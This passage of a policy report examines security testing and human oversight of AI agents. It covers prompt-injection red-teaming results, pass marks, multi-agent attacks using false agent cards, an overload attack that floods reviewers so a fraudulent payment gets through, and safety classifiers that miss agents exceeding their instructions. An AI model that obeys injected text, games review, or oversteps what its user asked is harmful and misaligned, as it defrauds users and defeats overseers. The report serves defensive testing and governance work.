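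Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then developed new attacks for this model with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. Their strongest attack worked 81% of the time on the test tasks, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

CAISI also tried each of five harmful tasks 25 times, and these repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious script. A pass mark based on the average could let an agent make up for running the script by refusing to send the email.

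*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later, larger public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running 13 newer models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

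A capable model is not necessarily robust. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws this conclusion from the competition, and *INFUSE* (2026) draws it from 41,824 attack runs on 19 models. An assessor therefore can't substitute a model's general ability score for a security test.

The competition's rates are hard to apply to real companies. Participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger, advantages real attackers rarely have. But the rates also include every failed attempt by inexperienced participants. Four people wrote all the attacks in four of the five families that worked most widely across scenarios and models, so a skilled attacker may do much better than average.

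The choice of attacks also matters, because a laboratory that collects its attacks from weak models could make a mediocre agent look secure. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

Results for a single model, Claude Opus 5, varied even more in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported a test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic published further results for Opus 5 in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1:

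| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| July, earlier attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Later, same attacker, with an older model answering some requests | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Later, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Later, stronger attacker, with added checks on what tools return | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The first increase probably has little to do with Opus 5 itself. In the later test, a safety filter sent requests that looked like hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 57% of all valid answers. The jump to 90.93% came from training the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage Anthropic does not expect real attackers to have.

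An assessor who tests Fable 5.1 as a product also tests Opus 4.8, which answers some of the requests. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the product, but every success came through Opus 4.8. It never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Even if those requests were independent, the absence of successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 0.1%. The sample is also unusual because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous. Customers buy the product with its filter, so a certificate should cover every model that may answer.

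### What a pass mark has to state

AI companies do not report these tests in a common form. VentureBeat compared documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score and Google gave no injection results. OpenAI has since reported that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 at average rates of 2.94% to 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

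A buyer cannot use such figures to rank these models against Anthropic's, because the attackers and scenarios differ. Even using the same attacker may not make the comparison fair. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing Shade results across models.

A usable pass mark has to state the attacker, the number of attempts, the confidence and the version. For the payments agent, it might read:

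> To limit how often hidden text diverts payments, version 4.2 of the agent, including any model that may answer in its place, shall request no transfer to an unlisted account in 6,000 trials, each with a different hostile invoice. The assessor shall use a named attack tool that has had five days to adapt to this version and has succeeded against a reference agent.

If the trials are close to independent, a pass gives 95% confidence that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of success in 100 attempts. The assessor counts all the agent's requests, even those the payment service would refuse, because the test measures the agent.

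The test includes a reference agent because a weak attacker would also produce 6,000 failed attacks. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a method of training models to resist injection, reports this problem with a tool that refines attacks against a chosen model. The tool made no progress against most of the defended models, and the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness.

Passing a test still shows only that an agent can resist attackers no better than the one in the test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through, and advised against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage. The payments company should therefore keep the rule that its payment service refuses unlisted accounts, however well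 the agent scores.

### SG17's planned report and CAICT's testbed

SG17 plans to give guidance on such tests in XSTR.sem-AIA, its technical report on evaluating agents. ITU expects the report in December 2027, nine months after the single-agent draft. Its editors intend to define security indicators for each of the four capabilities in that draft, from perception to action, and to recommend a test method for each indicator. An indicator for memory might be the share of planted false information that an agent later acts on. To measure this, the assessor would plant false account numbers for some suppliers in the agent's memory, give the agent a week of ordinary work, and then send it invoices from those suppliers.

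ITU says an earlier SG17 report, XSTR.se-AI, divides AI evaluation into data, model and environment. Dividing it by capability should make it easier to match tests to the requirements in the single-agent draft. But ITU's summary of XSTR.sem-AIA doesn't mention pass marks or the strength of the attacker. Unless the method specifies both, two laboratories could follow it and reach opposite verdicts, as the results for Opus 5 suggest.

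Staff at China Mobile, which supports XSTR.sem-AIA, also wrote a similar text for the IETF. *Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit. It proposes scoring an agent's test results and using the scores to give the agent a security rating. Buyers would find a rating convenient, but, much like CAISI's average over five tasks, it could hide one serious weakness among many good scores. A minimum score for each severe type of harm would prevent this.

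CAICT, the Chinese state research academy that also supports XSTR.sem-AIA, has built a Trusted Agent Testbed. ITU lists four kinds of test:

- **Protocol verification**, which presumably checks that agents exchange messages in the agreed form.
- **Benchmark tests**, which probably compare agents on the same set of tasks.
- **Collaborative tests**, in which agents appear to work on a task together.
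- **Security tests**, which presumably expose agents to attacks.

CAICT released version 1.0 of the Trustworthy AI Agent Testbed in 2025 with eight companies, including Tencent, Huawei and the security company 360, according to 360 Tech Engineering's *Inside the New Trustworthy AI Agent Testbed 1.0*. That account lists three test scenarios, while ITU lists four. Neither source gives pass marks or results. CAICT has also released M-ARC, a tool for inspecting agents on mobile devices.

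A shared testbed lets different laboratories test agents under the same conditions, which makes their results easier to compare. Governments are also working towards more comparable results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* brought together participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and six other members of an international network to align their methods for testing agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity.

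### Testing a group of agents

A test of a single agent can leave out how agents find and choose their partners. *A2ASecBench*, a benchmark for systems that use the A2A protocol, includes attacks on this step. In one, the attacker publishes a false agent card to pass off a malicious agent as trustworthy. In another, an agent hides harmful functions behind its public interface, passes the usual checks and disrupts the system after joining.

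To test for such attacks, the assessor has to control a group member with valid credentials. The assessor also has to look for harm throughout the system, because a hostile message to the online shop's email agent may have no visible effect on that agent but cause the complaints agent to open a customer's file.

If ten agents read the same hostile text and each obeys it 2% of the time, the probability that at least one obeys is about 18%, assuming their failures are independent. Agents that run the same model will often fail together, which makes it less likely that at least one obeys but more likely that several do. Shared failures are especially dangerous when one agent is supposed to check another's work, so a group test should record how often both fail in the same run.

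Fully testing every combination of agent versions in a group is impractical. Five agents with three versions each can form 243 combinations, and a laboratory can't spend five days attacking each one. It could check the controls outside the agents, such as the list of permitted channels, in every combination, and attack the agents themselves in only a sample of combinations.

Some failures may also take longer to appear than a normal test lasts. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit of model behaviour covers multi-agent scenarios and very long tasks relatively thinly. It adds that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents.

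### Known tests and new attacks

A standard based on tests may reward developers for passing those tests rather than for making secure agents. If the standard publishes its attacks, developers can train their models to resist those attacks in particular. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that a fixed set of attacks measures robustness only to that set, and that adaptive tests have repeatedly overturned the resulting scores. Fixed sets also quickly become too easy. Anthropic stopped reporting one well-known benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. A standards body that takes two years to revise a standard could easily be certifying agents against attacks that no longer work on any of them.

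Adaptive testing answers part of this objection. The standard would specify the attacker's time, tools and access, and the assessor would develop new attacks for each product. Gray Swan does something similar by holding new competitions and updating its benchmark with the attacks they produce. But adaptive tests cost more and are harder to repeat, and an agent might pass at one laboratory and fail at another with better red teamers. A fixed set of attacks is still useful as a cheap first test that every agent must pass before adaptive testing starts.

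The objection is much weaker for controls outside the model. If a developer prepares for the payment test by making the service refuse every unlisted account, they have fulfilled the requirement's purpose.

Monitoring after release can catch attacks that testers did not try. Many of the successful attacks in the competition left no trace in the agent's reply to the user, so an operator who relies on user complaints may never learn of them. The monitor should therefore compare the agent's actions with the task that the user set. It may still detect an attack only after the damage is done, which is acceptable for a payment that the bank can reverse but not for a leak of a customer's medical details. Assessors could add every new attack that operators find to the next test, and certificates could expire after a fixed period so that older agents are tested against those attacks too.

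## Human–machine collaboration and the limits of review

A monitor that flags a suspicious payment helps only if someone then decides what to do about it. Under human–machine collaboration, the basis of ITU's governance level, a person or an agent may make that decision, depending on the risk. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a choice developers can make separately from its capability. For example, developers may require a payments agent to ask before each transfer even if it could handle every invoice alone.

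### Forms of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. The main forms of oversight differ in when the person acts.

When each action requires approval, the agent waits for a person to accept it. For example, a finance employee must accept a proposed transfer before any money moves. This can prevent a loss altogether, but it takes a person's time for every action, including the harmless ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's platform for agents also has a more demanding version, in which the person can change an action's details or add missing context before it goes ahead.

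Under supervision, the agent carries on unless someone interrupts it. The employee watches payments as the agent prepares them and can halt the batch. This works for tasks slow enough for a person to notice a problem in time, but it is much less useful for a transfer that clears in seconds.

In an after-the-fact audit, the employee checks all completed payments or a sample of them. This is too late to prevent a loss, but it can reveal patterns that no single payment shows, such as ten small transfers to the same new supplier. It is best suited to actions the company can reverse.

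As people gain experience with agents, their oversight seems to shift partly from approval to supervision. The *Singapore Consensus* cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. The data do not establish how well these users supervise.

Developers can also place approvals at selected points in a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a method that chooses these points by estimating how long a person would need to find and correct a mistake and redo the affected work. Its 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the new method. But a method that minimises time could skip the check before a quick action that does lasting harm, such as emailing a confidential file.

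### The intervention threshold

ITU proposes a "dynamic" threshold for human intervention, which depends on risk, confidence and context. Agents would make low-risk decisions alone, while people would validate high-risk ones and leave an audit trail. ITU gives no formula, but a simple version compares the loss that a review can be expected to prevent with the cost of the review. The system sends an action to a person when

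*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it is, *d* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and *c* is the cost of one review.

Suppose that one payment in a thousand is fraudulent (*p* = 0.1%), each fraud costs $10,000, and each review costs $2. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of frauds prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.8 = $8 per review, so the review is worth its cost. A tired reviewer who catches 10% prevents an expected loss of only $1, so the company loses an average of $1 per review. Even when the payment, risk and price of labour are the same, whether a review is worth its cost depends on how well the reviewer works.

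The rule also gives the smallest loss worth reviewing, which is *c* / (*p* × *d*). This is $2,500 for the careful reviewer and $20,000 for the tired one. A company that sets its threshold once, assuming its reviewers stay alert, will therefore send them too much.

ITU's three factors fit the formula fairly easily. Risk covers *p* and *L*. Confidence affects *p*, and context can affect any of the formula's four terms. For example, a payment at midnight may be more suspicious and harder to check. ITU does not specify whose confidence it means. If it is the agent's own, an attacker who controls the agent can make it report that it is certain. It would be safer for code outside the model to estimate *p* from facts such as whether the company has paid the account before.

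The formula leaves out the cost of refusing good payments. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of them and each mistake costs $100 in delays and apologies, each review costs about $1 more. The careful reviewer is still worth employing at $3 per review.

The rule works poorly for rare disasters, because nobody knows *p* well enough. If the true chance of fraud could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, the careful reviewer could be worth anywhere from $0.80 to $80. For actions that could ruin the company, always requiring a person's approval is more sensible than relying on a calculation.

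Standards need to define "high-risk" in terms an assessor can apply. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an LLM play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and classify 125 actions by a coding agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer judged 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a standard that only requires human validation of "high-risk" actions lets operators use either reviewer's threshold.

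### When requests outnumber reviewers

A rule that is right for one payment can fail when many agents use it at once. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each of which sends a person 30 requests a day, and each request takes two minutes to review:

200 × 30 × 2 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours

A company that reviews 6,000 requests a day, at two minutes each, needs 25 people who do nothing else for eight hours a day. If one request in a thousand is harmful, about six arrive each day, and each reviewer sees one roughly every four days. With only five reviewers, each request gets 24 seconds.

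Agents already produce more than people can comfortably check. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, describes Anthropic's study of its own workforce. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour their users worked, and interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their work week.

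Volume lowers *d* because reviewers have less time for each request. Since almost every request is harmless, approving also becomes a habit and reviewers pay less attention, which is called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who hand over a task slowly lose the skill and awareness they need to correct the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. An employee who has not processed an invoice for two years may no longer notice what is wrong with one.

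More review can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, after which reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that the best review rate is below 100% because the simulation assumes reviewers tire, so it cannot prove that real reviewers behave this way.

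### How much reviewers catch

The best evidence on real reviewers comes from coding agents. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. Because most commands are harmless and people should approve them, a high approval rate is a problem only if reviewers also approve the dangerous ones.

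Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on human review with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

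Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have added little. Testers refused only six of them, so the two together would have caught 943 of 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the classifier as part of its product. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most employees, since they were not working on their own code, but knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful. Their lack of a personal stake does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same throughout.

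Non-programmers did much better in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The approval requests were few and in plain language, which probably helped.

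Yan also tested letting users set rules in advance, a popular remedy for approval fatigue. Participants in this group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. This suggests that fewer requests do not automatically make people more careful, although the comparison is not fully random because Yan recruited some of this group later than the others.

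Reviewers also cannot reliably tell when they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, so a company that assigns review to its least experienced staff may catch few faults.

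These results give a rough idea of when review pays. The table applies the earlier example, in which one action in a thousand causes a $10,000 loss, to the measured rates:

| Reviewer | Share caught | Expected loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% | $0.50 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | about 17% | $1.70 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers | 39% | $3.90 |
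| Yan's participants who approved every action | 59.6% | $5.96 |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | $8.90 |

At $2 per review, neither group of Anthropic's testers would be worth employing. The rates come from different tasks, so they do not show which reviewers are better. The time spent also differs, with Yan's participants taking about eight seconds on each request and the programmers who found a fault taking 10.8 minutes over the whole task, including their work with the agent.

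The information shown to reviewers can matter as much as their fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. An approval screen for payments should therefore state the effect ("pay 4,000 euros to an account this company has never used") and take this information from the payment service, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

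Since neither approval rates nor confidence reveal *d*, operators have to measure it. They can borrow Anthropic's method and plant test requests. A governance requirement might read:

> The operator shall plant requests for forbidden payments among the ordinary ones to detect reviewers who approve without checking. If reviewers refuse fewer than 80% of the planted requests in a month, the operator shall reduce the number of requests per reviewer. To test this, the assessor plants 100 such requests over a month without telling the reviewers. The operator passes if the reviewers refuse at least 80. The payment service discards every planted request, whatever the reviewer decides.

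Planted requests may also keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one planted request a month would do little to keep reviewers alert.

### Overload as an attack

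An attacker can lower *d* by increasing the volume of requests that people must review. ITU warns of attackers who send excessive requests for intervention so that tired reviewers rush their approvals. For instance, an attacker might send the payments agent 200 genuine but slightly irregular invoices, each of which needs a person's approval, and put a fraudulent one near the end.

Turan also simulated this attack and found that sending fewer routine actions to the reviewer makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. A cautious system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time after the attacker had added only 50 harmless ones. A system that sent 26% kept the attack success rate at zero until the attacker had added about 100, but it eventually failed too.

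Limiting the number of requests closes more of the gap. After an agent's twentieth request in an hour, the approval service could hold any further ones and alert the operator. A similar limit for each reviewer would help if the attacker uses several agents. The service should never approve a request just because nobody has answered. An attacker could use the limit to stop the agent from working, but a late payment is usually easier to correct than a fraudulent one. The service could also show reviewers the riskiest requests first, so that an attacker cannot time a fraudulent request to reach a reviewer who is already tired.

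### The crisis of review

ITU's workshop record predicts a "crisis of review". It assumes that agents cannot be trusted to review their own work or each other's. AI also produces work faster and more cheaply than people do. For important work, however, a person such as a company officer or regulator will always be responsible for the outcome. That person will either become a bottleneck or approve everything without checking, and anyone who insists on checking will lose business to someone who doesn't. ITU concludes that review should move "upstream of the action".

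Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews an agent's work, caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. But the classifier is not reliable enough to work alone where mistakes could be very serious. In a small test in March 2026, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

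The evidence for AI's speed, including Fortin's figures, is strong. The premise about responsibility is also sound, but being responsible for something does not require checking every item. A finance director is responsible for a company's accounts without reading each entry, because they can rely on rules, samples and other people's checks. Management-system standards can require a company to assign and train the people who do these checks.

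The intervention threshold is therefore a third option, besides letting human review become a bottleneck or a rubber stamp, because it reserves people's attention for the actions where it matters most. But it works only if the agents produce few enough of those actions. If the number of agents doubles every few months and the number of reviewers does not, the threshold has to keep rising, and eventually people will no longer see actions that they ought to check.

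ITU offers no evidence that careful reviewers lose business, though the pressure is plausible. Anthropic reports that business users of its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes. These users chose the mode themselves, so they may have been more productive anyway. Even so, a manager who sees that figure will probably not ask for more manual approvals.

### Moving review before the action

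ITU's remedy has three parts: a model of the system in which the agent acts, which outsiders can audit separately from the agent; a definition of safe behaviour in terms of that model; and evidence from the agent that its actions comply. People review the model and the definition, and a program checks the evidence. ITU compares this to civil engineering, where the corresponding parts are physical models, load limits and design files. It suggests treating agents as "regulated contractors" with explicit tasks and a duty to demonstrate compliance, rather than as employees with vague tasks and a lot of freedom, as many companies do now.

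AI research has a similar idea called Guaranteed-Safe AI. In *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, Miyazono describes it as an architecture in which AI systems produce intermediate outputs that others can verify. In its strictest form, the evidence is a mathematical proof that software meets a formal specification. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) noted that few specialists could write such specifications and proofs, but expected AI to help make up for the shortage.

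Some evidence also supports reviewing plans instead of single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch, because they may reject some as a matter of taste.

A tax rule is a good test of the full remedy. Suppose that a company has to withhold 10% of any payment above 1,000 euros to a contractor who has no valid tax certificate. The model is a payment record with an amount, a payee, a date and the tax withheld, linked to the official register of certificates. The definition of safe behaviour is:

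> The tax withheld is 10% of the amount if the payee is a contractor, the amount is above 1,000 euros and the register lists no certificate valid on the payment date. Otherwise it is zero.

The agent submits the completed record as evidence with each payment. A short program outside the agent looks up the certificate and repeats the calculation. For a 4,000-euro payment to a contractor without a certificate, it accepts the payment only if 400 euros was withheld. The program applies the rule the same way every time, so a tax specialist has to check the rule once, and again whenever the law changes, instead of checking every payment. ITU mentions Catala, a programming language for tax law, as an existing example of this approach.

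The specialist's job is harder than it looks, because an agent could divide the 4,000 euros into eight payments of 500 euros and every one would pass. If the law applies the limit to the year's total, the program is wrong and will repeat the mistake for every divided payment, whereas a tired reviewer's mistake affects only one. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), which discusses computer-checked mathematics, points out that people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. The company could test the program on cases that the tax office has already decided. A person would also have to settle some facts, such as whether a payee is a contractor or an employee.

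Negotiation is much harder to check automatically. Suppose a company's purchasing agent negotiates a year's deliveries with a freight company's agent. The buyer can set a few formal limits that a program can check, such as a maximum price, a maximum contract length and a ban on signing without approval. But the program cannot determine whether slower deliveries are a fair exchange for a lower price, or whether a bluff will damage the relationship. Nor could the agent submit evidence proving that no better deal was available.

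People may not know in advance what they want from the negotiation. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent and found that their idea of a correct result often changed as the agent worked. A complete definition of safe behaviour written before the talks begin would have to anticipate such changes.

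A person therefore has to judge the final offer, and the agent can easily influence that judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with a coding agent. In 86% of cases, they chose the option the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. A purchasing manager who reads the agent's recommendation first may do the same.

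As a precaution, the manager could rank price, speed and reliability before the talks and see the offer before the agent's advice. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. A better display may not be enough. In another study with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

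ITU's remedy can thus take most of the routine work away from reviewers and leave them more time for decisions like the freight contract, but it does not make those decisions easier to review.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, much like ITU's threshold. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene in, reverse, override or disregard what it does. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

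Article 14 does not generally require approval before each action. Supervision with a working stop button could satisfy it in many cases, but an audit afterwards probably could not on its own, because the overseer must be able to intervene.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not one that processes invoices, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 would therefore cover the screening agent but not the invoice agent, even though the invoice agent could lose the company far more money.

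The oversight duty does not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028. The amendment did not change what the duty requires. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that the EU has only given itself more time.

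European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, to turn Article 14 into technical specifications. Nannini and colleagues expect it to cover agents that carry out many steps alone, but in April 2026 the text was still a confidential working draft. According to Mitchell and colleagues, current governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it. The drafters could address this weakness. An operator could train its reviewers and give them a stop button, yet the reviewers could still miss 95% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions. Requiring operators to measure how many planted requests their reviewers refuse would expose such a failure.

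## Organisational duties for inventories, risk and incidents

Planting test requests among real ones achieves little unless someone at the company is responsible for reading the results and acting on them. Companies can assign these duties through ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the two frameworks ITU mentions.

### What the two frameworks cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide what to do about each risk, and consider how the systems could affect people outside it. It must also audit itself and correct the failings it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, event logs and suppliers,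 and the organisation may omit any control if it justifies the decision in writing. An independent body can audit the organisation and issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

The AI RMF, which NIST released in January 2023, is voluntary and does not lead to certification. It has four functions. Under Govern, a company with a payments agent would decide who owns the agent and who may approve changes to it. Under Map, it would work out what the agent is for and who loses money if it fails. Under Measure, it would test the agent and track the results. Under Manage, it would choose which risks to reduce first and prepare to switch the agent off.

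Neither framework determines what a particular agent can do. Suppose two companies use the same payments agent. One responds to the risk of fraud by limiting payments to a list of approved accounts. The other accepts the risk and buys insurance. Each has assessed the risk, recorded a decision and named someone responsible, so both could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although an auditor might question the second company's reasoning. Hidden text in an invoice could still divert a payment at the second company. The AI RMF allows the same choice, because it recommends evaluating a system's security but sets no pass mark.

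Both frameworks also predate the spread of agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe Singapore's January 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI as the first governance framework designed explicitly for agents. They also call it the only one that acknowledges risks from coordination between agents, such as errors that pass from one to the next.

### Agent inventories

A company cannot assess the risks of agents it does not know about. The AI RMF recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems. ITU warns that the usual method, registering everything in one global inventory, would "hardly be implementable anymore" because the number of agents is likely to grow quickly.

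If 10,000 employees each create one agent a month and each registration takes half an hour, registration takes 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 31 full-time employees. Where staff can build an agent in a few minutes, as on Alipay's platform, registering it takes longer than building it, so many people will skip registration. Entries also go out of date when a user connects a new tool, and an agent may start sub-agents that finish their work before anyone could register them.

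ITU suggests taking basic data from the inventories built into agent platforms instead. The table groups ITU's proposed fields and adds what the company might learn from each about a payments agent.

| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| Agent ID and name | Match a payment in the bank's log to an agent |
| Creator and owner | Find the person responsible now, who may not be the person who built the agent |
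| Dates of creation, last change and deletion | See whether the agent has changed since its last test, or should no longer be running |
| Triggers and autonomy | Learn whether the agent starts by itself when an invoice arrives |
| Connectors and links to data sources | See that the agent can reach both the mailbox and the bank |

The list is open-ended, and a standard should probably add the model version, because the date of the last change may stay the same if a supplier replaces the model without notice. Listing the credentials the agent uses and the other agents it can contact would also help.

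ITU notes that it is difficult to keep inventories consistent across platforms and to share data between the companies that provide platforms and those that adopt them. For example, one platform might record a person as an agent's owner while another records a department, so a company that merges their inventories could not reliably find who is responsible for an agent. A standards body could define each field, but adopters may need a contract to get the data from providers.

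Under a leaner rule, the company could collect these fields automatically for every agent and require a person to complete a risk assessment only for some. It would be sensible to require one for agents that can spend money or change official records, that can both read confidential data and write to outsiders, or that deal with other organisations' agents. An agent that only summarises its creator's meetings would not need one. If 2% of the 10,000 new agents met these criteria, the half-hour form would take 100 hours a month instead of 5,000. The company would have to apply the criteria to connected agents as a group, since two agents that look harmless separately can together leak a customer's file.

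Agents built from the same design could share a risk assessment, but each running copy needs its own ID in the logs so that investigators can tell which of fifty identical agents made a payment.

An automatic inventory also misses agents that run outside the company's platforms. If an employee runs an agent on a laptop with their own password, its activity looks like the employee's. Giving every approved agent separate credentials makes this easier to detect, because hundreds of requests an hour from a person's account would then look suspicious.

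The owner field is the most important for accountability, and software can keep it accurate:

> The agent platform shall suspend any agent whose owner has left the company, so that the agent cannot act without supervision. To test this, the assessor creates an agent, closes its owner's staff account and sends the agent a task. The platform passes if the agent does nothing until a new owner accepts responsibility for it.

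### Agents from different organisations

A company's inventory does not cover the agents of its suppliers and customers, even though its own agents may interact with them. Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government. A system's tier depends on the two interacting agents that share the least governance. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as those of a marketplace. Open environments have no common authority.

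A company chooses its tier by deciding where to deploy its agents, but its tier can also change without the company noticing. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers, which are currently represented by people. If a supplier started using an agent too, Walmart's system would include an agent that Walmart doesn't govern. If an organisation in that position had tested its agent only with people, its tests would no longer match how the agent was used.

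Gradient Institute identifies four governance practices that become harder to carry out when agents interact: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. The table gives examples of who can act on each.

| Practice | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (tracing an outcome to an agent and the party behind it) | The organisation logs every step and links each agent to a named owner | Participants sign their own logs, and shared infrastructure joins them | Organisations can trace only agents whose operators adopt voluntary identity standards |
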